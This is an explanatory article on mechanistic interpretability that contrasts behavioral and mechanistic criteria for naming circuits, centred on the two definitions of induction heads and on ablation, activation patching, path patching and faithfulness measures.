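# Behavioral and mechanistic criteria for identifying circuits in neural networks

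## What does it mean to say that part of a network forms a circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside the network as well as the outputs themselves. One of its main units of explanation is the circuit, a set of the network's parts and the connections between them that researchers propose as the cause of a particular behavior. Many of the field's terms are labels for such parts. They include "induction heads", which help continue repeated text, "retrieval heads", which attend to the relevant passage in a long document, and the "refusal mechanism", which leads a chatbot to turn down harmful requests.

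These labels rest on different kinds of evidence. A *behavioral criterion* is based on a part's observable behavior, such as where it attends or what it outputs on chosen inputs. A *mechanistic criterion* is based on what the part causes and by what steps, as shown by interventions or by the network's weights (the numbers set during training). The same term is often used under both criteria, and a head can meet one but not the other, so a reader who sees "induction head" in a paper cannot tell from the term alone which criterion the head has met.

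### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A name like "Ralph" may be a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, in a step called embedding. Each layer then adds to the vector at each token position, and the running total is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only by adding to it ("writing") and extracting information from it ("reading").

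A layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. If h is the residual stream, and one leaves out some rescaling, layer n computes

h′ₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(hₙ₋₁)

hₙ = h′ₙ + MLPₙ(h′ₙ)

The final vector is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP block. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts this vector into one score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the network's most probable next token.

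We can speak of a single part's contribution because the parts' outputs are added together. Textbooks usually describe a layer as stacking the results of its attention heads and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products, so the heads within a layer work independently. Removing one head therefore deletes one term from the sum, although later layers then receive a slightly different input and their outputs can change too.

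An attention head has two halves with separate weights. The *query-key part*, or QK part, determines where the head reads. It scores every pair of positions and converts the scores into attention weights:

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

Here x is the residual stream that enters the head, the W's are weight matrices, and the softmax turns scores into positive shares that add up to one. A language model also masks out later positions, so that a token can attend only to itself and to what came before. The entry Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i pays to position j. The *output-value part*, or OV part, determines what the head writes once it has read. At position i the head adds

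Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

to the stream. Elhage and colleagues offer a thought experiment to show how separable the halves are. Run the model once and record every head's attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen. In a model that has attention heads and no MLP blocks, the logits in the second run are a simple linear function of the tokens, and the OV parts do all the remaining work. A plot of a head's attention pattern, the most common picture in this literature, therefore displays the product of the QK part and gives no information about the OV part.

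### Components and circuits

A *component* is any part of a network that researchers can study or alter separately, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a neuron. The term *circuit* came into the field through research on image recognition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and defined a circuit as a computational subgraph, meaning a set of features (single neurons or combinations of neurons in a layer) and the weighted connections between them. In one of its examples, neurons that respond to lines and simple curves feed neurons that detect curves at a particular orientation, which feed detectors for circles and spirals.

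In language models, the nodes are more often whole attention heads and MLP blocks, connected through the residual stream. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) defines a circuit as a group of heads that compose across layers, where an earlier head writes some structure into the stream and a later head reads it.

Any set of attention heads is a subgraph of the network, so a circuit claim is informative only if it specifies a behavior and a range of inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two lines of work. Some researchers collect a dataset of prompts that exercise a capability and look for a small set of components that recovers the network's performance on it. Others trace how the network arrived at its answer to a single prompt. A circuit found from a single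 prompt may not apply to other prompts, and even one found from a dataset is not guaranteed to hold outside it.

The basic way to test such claims is *ablation*, which means removing a component's contribution and measuring what changes. Researchers can set the component's output to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input.

### Two heads with the same attention pattern

An invented example shows how the criteria can give different results. Suppose a prompt begins "The code word is heron", continues for several sentences about something else, and ends "The code word is". The network correctly predicts "heron", with a logit of 9, compared with 7 for the runner-up, "falcon". At the final position, heads 3 and 8 each place 90 percent of their attention on the earlier "heron", so they look the same on an attention plot.

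Ablating head 3 alone lowers the logit of "heron" to 5, and the network answers "falcon". Ablating head 8 alone changes neither the logit nor the answer. Both heads meet a behavioral criterion such as "attends to the earlier answer", but only head 3 meets a mechanistic criterion that requires an effect on the answer.

The formula for a head's output shows how this can happen. The two heads share the same Aᵢⱼ and differ in W_O W_V, so head 8 may read "heron" and write something that hardly touches the logits. (It may also be that some other head makes up for the loss of head 8, in which case the ablation understates what head 8 does. A null result needs as much care as a positive one.)

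*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads of the language model Mistral-7B by where it landed, over 102,400 token positions taken from four novels. About 60 percent went to "sinks", tokens such as the beginning-of-text marker that a head can attend to when it has nothing to contribute. This figure may be high because Oskin defines sinks broadly, including the first 64 positions of every window, but a large share of the attention evidently carries no information. Oskin divided the rest among twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. For the median head, the leading operation accounted for only 23 percent, so naming the head after that operation would leave out most of what its attention does.

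Some evidence also suggests that the QK part alone is a poor substitute for the whole head. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a method for finding the training examples that give rise to induction heads. The method worked less well when the researchers replaced their measure of the full head with one that covered only whether the head attended to the right place. This evidence is indirect because the test was about training data rather than how to label heads.

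### Causal importance and verified mechanism

Ablating head 3 shows that it matters, but not how it works. The head may copy, with its OV part raising the logit of whatever token it attends to. Or it may write something like "a wading bird", which a later MLP block turns into "heron". Ablation would produce the same drop from 9 to 5 in either case. To distinguish the two accounts, we need an input for which they predict different results. We can change the code word to "teapot" and ablate head 3 again. The logit of "teapot" should fall substantially if the head copies, but stay the same if the head only writes information about birds.

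The mechanistic side of the distinction therefore includes both causal importance and verified mechanisms. *Causal importance* is the change in the network's behavior when someone alters a component. A *verified mechanism* is a step-by-step account of the computation whose distinctive predictions, like the one about the teapot, have held up under interventions. The observable signature, causal importance and a verified mechanism are three grades of evidence, each supporting a stronger claim than the one before. A higher grade does not always include the lower ones, since a component can matter a great deal without showing the signature researchers were looking for.

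Ablation can show that a component is important for a behavior without showing what the component does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this on a device that engineers already understand completely, the chip in an early Atari console. They removed each of the 3,510 transistors in a simulation of the chip, one at a time, and tested whether it could still start each of three games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining few hundred stopped only some of the games. Some of these transistors were needed for just one game, so the ablation results would suggest calling those needed only for Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors". The results are correct but the label is wrong, because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding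 binary digits, that one game happens to use and another doesn't.

Several recent papers draw the same distinction for neural networks. According to Barez and colleagues, showing that an intervention changes behavior is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to refusal. If a layer's activations (the values the network computes there) correlate with refusing, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result justifies claiming to have found *the* refusal mechanism, or expecting the effect to hold against new jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusal). Joshi and colleagues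 take their levels of evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose ladder runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. The lower two rungs correspond fairly well to signature and causal importance. The top rung concerns what would have happened on one particular input under a different intervention, which can be answered without describing the steps.

Lin and Liu (2026) argued in *Position* that "validation is not identification" and checked ten well-known interpretability papers for this distinction. None had a section stating the assumptions under which its causal claim would follow from its tests. Five offered a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the behavior, as causal support without separating validation from identification. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, so these counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

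Olah and colleagues offered more complete evidence in their seven arguments for calling certain InceptionV1 neurons curve detectors, which cover most of the range of evidence. Three concern the neurons' responses. The photographs that excite them most contain curves, artificial curves also excite them, and as an image is rotated, one neuron stops responding and its neighbor starts. A fourth argument is that images generated from scratch to excite a neuron contain curves. Olah and colleagues count this as a causal link. It does show that the image affects the neuron, but it leaves open what the neuron does for the rest of the network. The last three arguments concern the circuit. A procedure for detecting curves can be read from the incoming weights, the downstream neurons are ones that would need curves, and when the researchers set all the weights by hand according to their understanding,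 the result behaved much like the original. A wrong account would be unlikely to pass this last test, but the neurons could still respond to something else on rare inputs.

### Extensional and intensional properties

Computer scientists have long distinguished, similarly, between what a program computes and how it computes it. In *Extensional collapse situations I*, Bucciarelli (2011) explains that a property of a program is extensional if every program that computes the same function shares it, and intensional otherwise. For example, whether a program finishes on the input 0 is an extensional property, while whether it takes more than 100 steps to do so is intensional.

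Bucciarelli adds that where the line falls depends on what one counts as observable. Suppose one program returns "true" without inspecting its input, and another inspects its input and then returns "true" whatever it finds. They compute the same function as long as every input is a proper truth value. If the inputs can also include computations that never end, the programs differ, because the one that inspects its input will hang on those.

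The meaning of "behavioral" in interpretability likewise depends on the unit being studied. Barez and colleagues use the word only for the inputs and outputs of the whole network, so an attention pattern counts as internal. When researchers label attention heads, the unit is the head, and its attention pattern is part of its observable behavior. Applying a behavioral criterion to a component can therefore require full access to the network's internals and still show nothing about how the component works.

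### Why the choice of criterion matters

People use a label to predict how a component will behave on inputs they have not tried. Someone who calls head 3 a copying head will expect it to copy "teapot" without having tested that word. Jonas and Kording similarly note that a transistor's importance for one game is unlikely to generalize to others. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A researcher who tested it only on photographs of animals could reasonably call it a cat detector, but that label would not predict its response to cars.

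An account of the mechanism can predict a circuit's behavior even on phrases nobody has thought to test. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a single head may raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK part makes it attend back to "keep" from either "in" or "at". Its OV part then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" based on "keep" alone, without information about which preposition came last. The head must therefore also favor "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". We can deduce this error from the weights, but a test set of ordinary English would probably never have revealed it.

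Safety work relies heavily on predictions of this sort. Barez and colleagues write that mechanistic analysis is needed, among other uses, to verify that a model *lacks* some capability and to provide guarantees that hold beyond the inputs in the evaluation. They also stress that such analysis requires computing and researchers' time and slows iteration. Behavioral labels are far quicker to check, which partly explains why they are so common.

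## Why do induction heads have two definitions, and do both pick out the same heads?

Researchers at Anthropic have defined induction heads twice. Under both definitions, when a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head raises the probability of B. The first definition, from 2021, also specifies how the head does this. The second, from 2022, covers only what the head does on a standard test. In small models without MLP blocks, the two definitions agree well. In larger models, researchers could apply only the second, and some of the heads it selects do quite different things on ordinary text.

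### The mechanism in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues found the first induction heads in a model with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. Suppose its input mentions "Ada Lund" near the start, with each name a single token, and the latest token is a second "Ada". To predict "Lund" by copying, a head at the second "Ada" has to attend to the earlier "Lund". But an attention score depends only on what the residual stream holds at the two positions, and in the first layer the stream at "Lund" holds nothing about the token before it. One-layer models therefore never form induction heads. With two layers it takes three steps:

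1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* at "Lund" attends one position back and writes, in effect, "preceded by Ada" into the stream at "Lund".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a vector called a *query* from the second "Ada" and compares it with a vector called a *key* at every earlier position. The key at "Lund" now contains "preceded by Ada", so the two match and "Lund" receives most of the attention.
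3. The head's OV part reads "Lund" itself and raises the logit of "Lund".

If "Ada" has not occurred before, no key matches. The head then attends to the first token of the text and writes almost nothing.

Step 2 is an example of *K-composition*, in which the output of one head goes into the keys of a later head. (In Q-composition it goes into the queries, and in V-composition into what the later head copies.) If e(t) is the embedding of token t, the induction head's score for attending from position i to position j contains the term

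e(xᵢ)ᵀ · W_Qᵀ W_K · W_O′ W_V′ · e(xⱼ₋₁)

where the primed matrices belong to the previous-token head. The term compares the current token with the token *before* position j. The token at j itself plays no part in it, and matters only in step 3, when the head copies.

If this account is right, the product of matrices in the middle of the term should favor pairs of identical tokens, and the OV part should map each token onto its own logit. Elhage and colleagues checked both predictions with eigenvalues. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix M if Mv = λv for some nonzero vector v. Here v is a weighted mix of tokens, and a positive λ in the OV part means that attending to the mix raises the logits of that same mix. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the two-layer model, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues for both the middle product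 and the OV part.

The check could look circular, because the researchers had first noticed these heads for their unusually strong K-composition. They reply that strong composition could have had either sign, and that the selection did not favor positive eigenvalues in the OV part.

A more serious limit is that positive eigenvalues only show copying on average. In a vocabulary of two tokens, for example, suppose attending to the first token changes the first and second logits by +5 and −4, and attending to the second changes them by +2 and −1. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 3 and 1, both positive, yet attending to the second token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

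They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which they considered probably the hardest test for these heads. The heads still attended to the right places. In 2021 this test was a check on an account based mainly on the weights, but three months later the same kind of test became the definition of an induction head.

### The definition by test scores

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether these heads also explain in-context learning, the use of earlier text in the prompt to predict better without any change to the weights. They wanted an answer for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Their earlier paper, they admitted, had been "a bit vague on the exact definition": it had found a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and named the heads in that cluster. Analyzing the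 weights was much harder in large models with MLP blocks. So they defined an induction head as any head with two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- *Prefix matching*: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- *Copying*: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

This definition does not require previous-token heads or K-composition, so a head that meets it through another mechanism is still an induction head.

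To score prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the rarest, and repeated the sequence four times after a start marker. The score is the average attention that the head pays to the right target:

prefix-matching score = (1/|R|) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

Here i runs over R, the positions in the second and later copies, and j runs over the earlier positions whose preceding token is the same as the token at i. (The paper describes an average of single attention weights, which could not exceed 0.5 with four copies. Since the published scores go up to 0.94, the researchers presumably added up the weights for each position first.)

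For the copying score, they converted the head's output directly into logits, subtracted the mean, kept only the increases and computed the share of the total increase that went to the attended token. The score runs from −1, for a head that raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, for a head that raises only the logit of the attended token.

Take three random tokens repeated twice: "moss seven lamp moss seven lamp". The table gives invented attention weights for two heads, P and Q.

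| Current token | Right target | P's attention to target | Q's attention to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "moss" (position 4) | "seven" (position 2) | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| "seven" (position 5) | "lamp" (position 3) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| "lamp" (position 6) | "moss" (position 4) | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| **Prefix-matching score** | | **0.80** | **0.07** |

Suppose Q puts most of its remaining attention on the earlier copy of the current token, so that at the second "moss" it attends to the first. Suppose also that each head raises only the logit of the token it attends to, which gives both a copying score of 1. After the second "moss", P then promotes "seven" and Q promotes "moss". Only P is an induction head, even though both copy equally well.

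It is easy to mistake a nearby token for the target. The researchers corrected the paper's main definition in September 2022, but the procedure in its appendix still refers to tokens that "preceded" the same token. Anyone who implemented that wording would look for attention from the second "seven" to "moss" instead of "lamp".

Testing on random tokens rules out a simpler strategy. A head at "New" might attend to an earlier "York" simply because "York" often follows "New", whether or not it did so earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models copy in roughly this way, and on ordinary text the result can look just like induction. In a random sequence, no token is especially likely to follow any other, so a head can find the right target only from the repetition.

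The definition is also easy to apply, because it doesn't require working out how a head finds its target. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum used it to search publicly available models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onward.

The most direct evidence that the behavioral and mechanistic definitions agree on which heads are induction heads comes only from small attention-only models, which are simple enough for both to apply. In these models, Olsson and colleagues compared the copying score with the eigenvalues of the OV part, and the prefix-matching score with the eigenvalues of the K-composition term. Both pairs correlated well.

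### Weaker evidence in larger models

Olsson and colleagues were open about how much their case depended on model size. They graded the evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning and that they contribute *most* of it:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
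| Most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss (its penalty for poor predictions) was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This is a broader measure than success at learning a task from a few examples. In every model with more than one layer, the difference grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss. Induction heads formed during the same period. This correlation holds in large models as well as small ones, but many other things could have changed during that period, including other kinds of composition between heads.

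Olsson and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by altering the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the previous token's key, in a proportion learned during training. This "smeared key" provides what a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. If the K-composition account is right, one-layer models should now be able to learn induction. In-context learning did improve in the altered one-layer models, and it improved earlier in training in the deeper ones. The result supports the account of what induction minimally requires, but they note that large models may also use other mechanisms.

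The causal grades rest mainly on more than 50,000 ablations, all in small models. Removing induction heads from the attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers ran no ablations on the full-scale models, partly because the computation required grows faster than model size. The label "mechanistic" in the large-model column rests instead on an analogy to the small models and an argument that heads which copy repeated text must help with at least some predictions. At the time, the researchers could not reverse engineer induction heads in any model with MLP blocks.

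The ablations the researchers mainly reported also missed any influence a head has on where later heads attend, because when they removed a head, they kept every later head's attention pattern as it had been in the intact model. A previous-token head contributes to induction through this influence, so a low score on this test would not show that such a head is unimportant.

Even in small models, whether a head was labeled an induction head sometimes failed to match the effect of removing it. One six-layer model contained a head that did not count as an induction head, yet removing it had much the same effect as undoing the abrupt change in training. Another had a single induction head whose removal changed in-context learning in the opposite direction from usual. Olsson and colleagues listed both cases as unexplained.

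### What the shared name conceals

By this point the term "induction head" covered two claims, and readers began to merge them. Researchers had found heads in large models that passed a behavioral test, but they had explained the mechanism of similar heads only in very small models. In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, Alexandre Variengien, who had spent six months on interpretability research at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that many people he had met believed the mechanism had been worked out in large language models.

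He observed that texts introducing the subject often shift from one definition to the other. They describe induction heads as a two-head circuit, then call the heads important because they may account for most in-context learning, which is a claim about heads selected by their scores. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) follows this pattern fairly closely. It credits the 2022 paper with identifying induction circuits as a fundamental mechanism in language models, then lists the steps of the circuit that the 2021 paper had worked out in a two-layer model. Demidov and Goswami's teaching page *Induction* (2024) places the behavioral definition under the heading "Mechanistic Interpretation of Induction Head" and explains it with K-composition.

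According to Variengien, every head with the two-head mechanism also meets the behavioral definition. The reverse does not follow because, on his account, the two-head circuit is only the simplest way to build an induction head, and a head's behavior on random tokens reveals little about its behavior in general.

### More than one way to do induction

Elhage and colleagues called the two-head circuit "minimal", and evidence since then suggests that the qualification matters. They later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of how the heads in the two-layer model connect. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens, which could help them match longer phrases.

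In another comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured how much the simple account leaves out. In similar two-layer models, he replaced a head's attention with an idealized pattern and checked how much of the increase in loss from ablating the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the loss difference. For the induction head, attending only to exact "A B … A" matches, or otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65 percent. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10 percent, leaving about a quarter of the effect unexplained in about the simplest models that can have induction heads. Variengien cites experiments with causal scrubbing, a more systematic way of testing such hypotheses, that also found paths beyond the simple circuit.

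GPT-2 seems to contain a different mechanism, which Olsson and colleagues call "pointer arithmetic". In the sequence "moss seven lamp moss", an earlier head at the second "moss" attends to the first and copies its *position*, 1. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift this position forward by one and attends to position 2, which holds "seven". The K-composition circuit reaches the same token by storing "preceded by moss" at "seven" in advance.

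The two mechanisms could produce identical scores, but ablating the previous-token heads should disable a head that relies on K-composition and leave a pointer-arithmetic head largely intact. Knowing only that a head in GPT-2 passes the test is therefore not enough to predict how the ablation would affect it.

### High scores and other jobs

Variengien's point about random tokens concerns what the head does once meaningful text is available. He suspects that some heads carry out complicated processing on ordinary text and fall back on induction when random tokens leave them nothing else to use. The best examples come from the 2022 paper itself. In their 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues examined three heads that they counted as induction heads:

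| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

When a text repeats the same sentences in English, French and German, the translation head attends to the word in an earlier language that corresponds to the next word in the current one, even where the word order differs. The pattern-matching head works on made-up, numbered lines that each fit one of several templates, such as a month followed by an animal, with the number serving as the line's label. At "January bird" it attends mainly to the label of "April fish", which fits the same template, rather than that of "grey bird", which shares a word but fits a different template. On a range of such problems, it placed about 65 percent of its attention correctly.

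Nobody could have predicted either ability from the scores. It is also unclear whether the translation head meets the definition, because its copying score is only 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. Olsson and colleagues suggest that later layers may need to process the head's output before it affects the prediction.

They draw a more hopeful conclusion from these heads than Variengien does. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general operation that finds something *similar* to the current token and continues by analogy. Copying English would then be translation from English into English. If so, the random-token test detects the simplest form of a real mechanism, and the name fits better than it seems to. But this is a hypothesis, and they had not traced the mechanism in a model large enough to have such heads.

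GPT-2 small is a more awkward case because researchers have traced the surrounding circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied sentences like "After Ruth and Omar left the office, Omar sent a letter to", which should end with "Ruth". Some heads register that "Omar" has occurred twice. A second group, the S-inhibition heads, uses this information to steer attention at the end of the sentence away from "Omar". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and output it.

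Variengien picks out four heads from this circuit, numbered by layer and then by position within the layer. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 belong to the group that registers the repetition, and 9.6 and 9.9 are name movers. All four are in the top tenth of GPT-2 small's heads on both copying and prefix matching. On this sentence, though, neither pair helps by continuing a repeated sequence:

- At the second "Omar", an induction head should attend to "left", the word that followed the first "Omar". Predicting "left" would be no use here. The output of 5.5 and 6.9 matters because later heads use it to tell which name is the repeated one.
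- At the final "to", heads 9.6 and 9.9 attend to "Ruth". The word "to" has not appeared before, so there is no earlier match for them to follow.

The top tenth is a generous cutoff, about 14 of the model's 144 heads. A stricter one might exclude some of the four, but it wouldn't solve the problem for heads 5.5 and 6.9, which Wang and colleagues call induction heads. The copying score measures a head's direct effect on the logits, whereas in this circuit these two heads work through other heads.

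A label can also fail because a head does different things within a single prompt. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* traces how a small model predicts the names of a function's arguments when they recur in the docstring, the description written beneath the function's first line. Head 1.4 acts as a rough previous-token head in one part of the prompt and as an induction head in another, so the label "induction head" is accurate only at some positions. In the minimal mechanism, separate heads in separate layers perform these two roles. The proposed circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance, so even the two roles together may not fully describe head 1.4.

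### Low scores and missing cases

The test may also miss some induction heads. In a reply to a reader, Variengien described a measure of how much a head depends on distant text. The researchers replaced the distant part of the head's input with text from an unrelated document and measured how much the model's loss increased. Some heads in GPT-2 small depended heavily on distant text but scored low on the induction tests. This was an informal report, and Variengien did not know what these heads were doing. They might perform induction only on natural text, in which case the definition misses real induction heads, or they might use context in some unrelated way, in which case it correctly excludes them.

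Random tokens also test a narrower ability than the definition suggests. Olsson and colleagues wrote that the rule "A B … A → B" applies whatever A and B are, although they noted that some heads may specialize in certain tokens. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) found that language models can follow patterns made of random tokens, but do so less well when the tokens are rare. The standard test would tend to miss this because it leaves out the rarest tokens. The 2025 result concerns whole models, so it does not show which heads fail, but it is evidence against treating a high score as proof that a head applies the rule to any token.

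### The scores as a starting point

Variengien himself defends the 2022 definition. He thinks its creators meant the scores as a starting point for investigating a head and chose a continuous measure for this reason. The paper supports this reading, since Olsson and colleagues state that real heads never show the two properties perfectly and that their measurements form a continuum, although some heads clearly stand out from chance. They also set out to show that heads chosen by behavior implement the known mechanism in small models, which would have been true by definition if they had included the mechanism in the definition.

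This is a good defense of the paper, but not of everyone who has used the scores since. Choosing a cutoff turns a continuous score into a label, and many researchers have also dropped half of the definition. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes induction heads as raising the probability of B, but tracks their formation with the prefix-matching score, which measures only attention. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) ranks heads by that score alone and ablates the top 1 and 3 percent. A ranking like this yields some "induction heads" in any model, however low the scores are. It can also include heads that do the opposite of what the name describes. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads, in their models with more than 16 layers, that match prefixes well but lower the logit of the token they attend to.

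## What tests show that a component carries out a mechanism?

A high score on the repeated-token test doesn't show whether a head affects the network's answers on other text, or by what steps. To find out, researchers change something inside the network and compare the result with what they expected. The tests below differ in how specific that expectation is, and are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

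| Test | What researchers replace | What they measure | What a positive result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | A component's output, with zero, an average or its output on an unrelated input | The drop in performance | That the component makes no difference |
| Activation patching | A component's output, with its output on a matched prompt that has a different answer | The shift from one answer toward the other | That the component carries nothing that separates the two prompts |
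| Path patching | What one component passes to one other component | The same shift | That the effect runs only through other routes |
| Interchange intervention | An activation that supposedly stands for a step in an algorithm, with its value on another input | Whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts | That the activation matters but does not behave like that step |
| Causal scrubbing | Every activation that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant or interchangeable | How much performance survives | That the hypothesis omits information with a large effect on average performance |

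### Ablation and the choice of replacement

An ablation replaces a component's output with another value. If that value is zero, later layers may fail because the input is unusual, not because they lack information, since the component's output was almost never zero during training. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score a chatbot's answers), describes zero ablation as outside the network's normal range "by construction" and suggests using it when no contrasting pair of inputs exists.

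Replacing a component's output with its average keeps the component's usual contribution and removes only the variation between inputs. But the average can be a value that the component never produces. For example, a head that writes +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half has an average output of 0. Resampling avoids this problem by using the component's actual output on another, randomly chosen input.

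Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) defends resampling on the grounds that people who say a component doesn't matter usually mean that its output carries none of the information about the current input that the behavior depends on. Resampling tests this by removing that information while leaving the output otherwise normal. Substituting enormous numbers would instead test whether the network uses the output at all, and would break almost any network.

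The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* shows how mean ablation can mislead. Suppose a network estimates some quantity, and replacing an irrelevant module's output with its average happens to raise the estimates. The module will look useful on data where the network already guesses too high, because the ablation increases the error, and harmful on data where it guesses too low, because the ablation reduces the error.

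Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, find no consensus on which value should replace an ablated component's activation, and point out that the replacement value itself can cause part of the measured damage. This choice can determine whether researchers find a circuit at all. The forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a one-head circuit that appeared under zero ablation and disappeared under mean ablation.

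Even a well-chosen ablation does not measure a component's share of an effect. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. One early head recorded the token to the left of the gap and another recorded the token to the right. Later heads used both records to find the matching passage and copy from it. In one model, repetition raised the log probability of the correct token by 3.59 nats. Ablating the head for the left token reduced this gain by 2.10 nats, and ablating the head for the right token reduced it by 2.11. These reductions add up to more than the whole gain because both ablations disrupt the same copying step.

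### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching tests whether a component carries a particular piece of information, not just whether it matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as three runs. The first uses the original, "clean" prompt and stores every activation. The second uses a "corrupt" prompt that lacks the information the answer depends on. The third repeats one of these runs with a single component's activation taken from the other.

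The swap can go in either direction. *Noising* puts a corrupt activation into the clean run and tests necessity by checking whether the right answer disappears. *Denoising* puts a clean activation into the corrupt run and tests sufficiency by checking whether the right answer comes back. This is sufficiency in a weak sense, because the rest of the network still runs and can build on the restored activation.

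Noising and denoising often identify different components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a toy network that continues "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds when both words are present. Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the behavior, so noising identifies all of them. If the corrupt prompt changes both words, denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head supplies "Nobel" while "Peace" is still missing.

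Redundant components produce the opposite pattern. If two heads each supply the answer independently, noising one changes nothing, while denoising either is enough to restore the answer. A researcher who only noises or only denoises can therefore miss components that matter.

Patching doesn't show which steps a component carries out. In the earlier code word example, the corrupt prompt could replace "heron" with "teapot". If patching head 3 switches the network's answer to "teapot", the head carries information about the code word, but it could be either copying the word or describing it.

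### Path patching

Path patching changes the output that one later component receives from an earlier component, and leaves that output unchanged for the others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes this as patching the network's connections as well as its components.

This can help separate the two accounts of head 3. If the head copies "heron" straight to the output, patching the connection from the head to the final logits should have nearly the full effect. If a later MLP block does the translating, patching the connection from the head to that block should matter instead.

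In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy network, preserving the output "Prize" while noising everything else requires leaving three connections intact: "Nobel" to the head, the head to the neuron, and "Peace" to the neuron. In a denoising experiment, restoring only the two connections into the neuron is enough to recover "Prize". Restoring any complete cross-section of a circuit recovers the behavior, whatever happened upstream, so a successful denoising experiment may identify only the circuit's last stage.

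### How much of the behavior a circuit reproduces

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure what remains. *Faithfulness* is the extent to which the circuit alone reproduces the network's behavior, often expressed as a share:

share recovered = (M_circuit − M_ablated) / (M_full − M_ablated)

M is a measure of the behavior. M_full is its value in the intact network, M_circuit is its value when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and M_ablated is its value when the circuit is ablated as well.

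For the code word, M could be the logit of "heron" minus the logit of "falcon", which is 9 − 7 = 2 in the intact network. Suppose it is −3 with everything ablated, and 1 when a proposed circuit of heads 2, 3 and 5 is left running. The share recovered is

(1 − (−3)) / (2 − (−3)) = 4/5 = 80 percent

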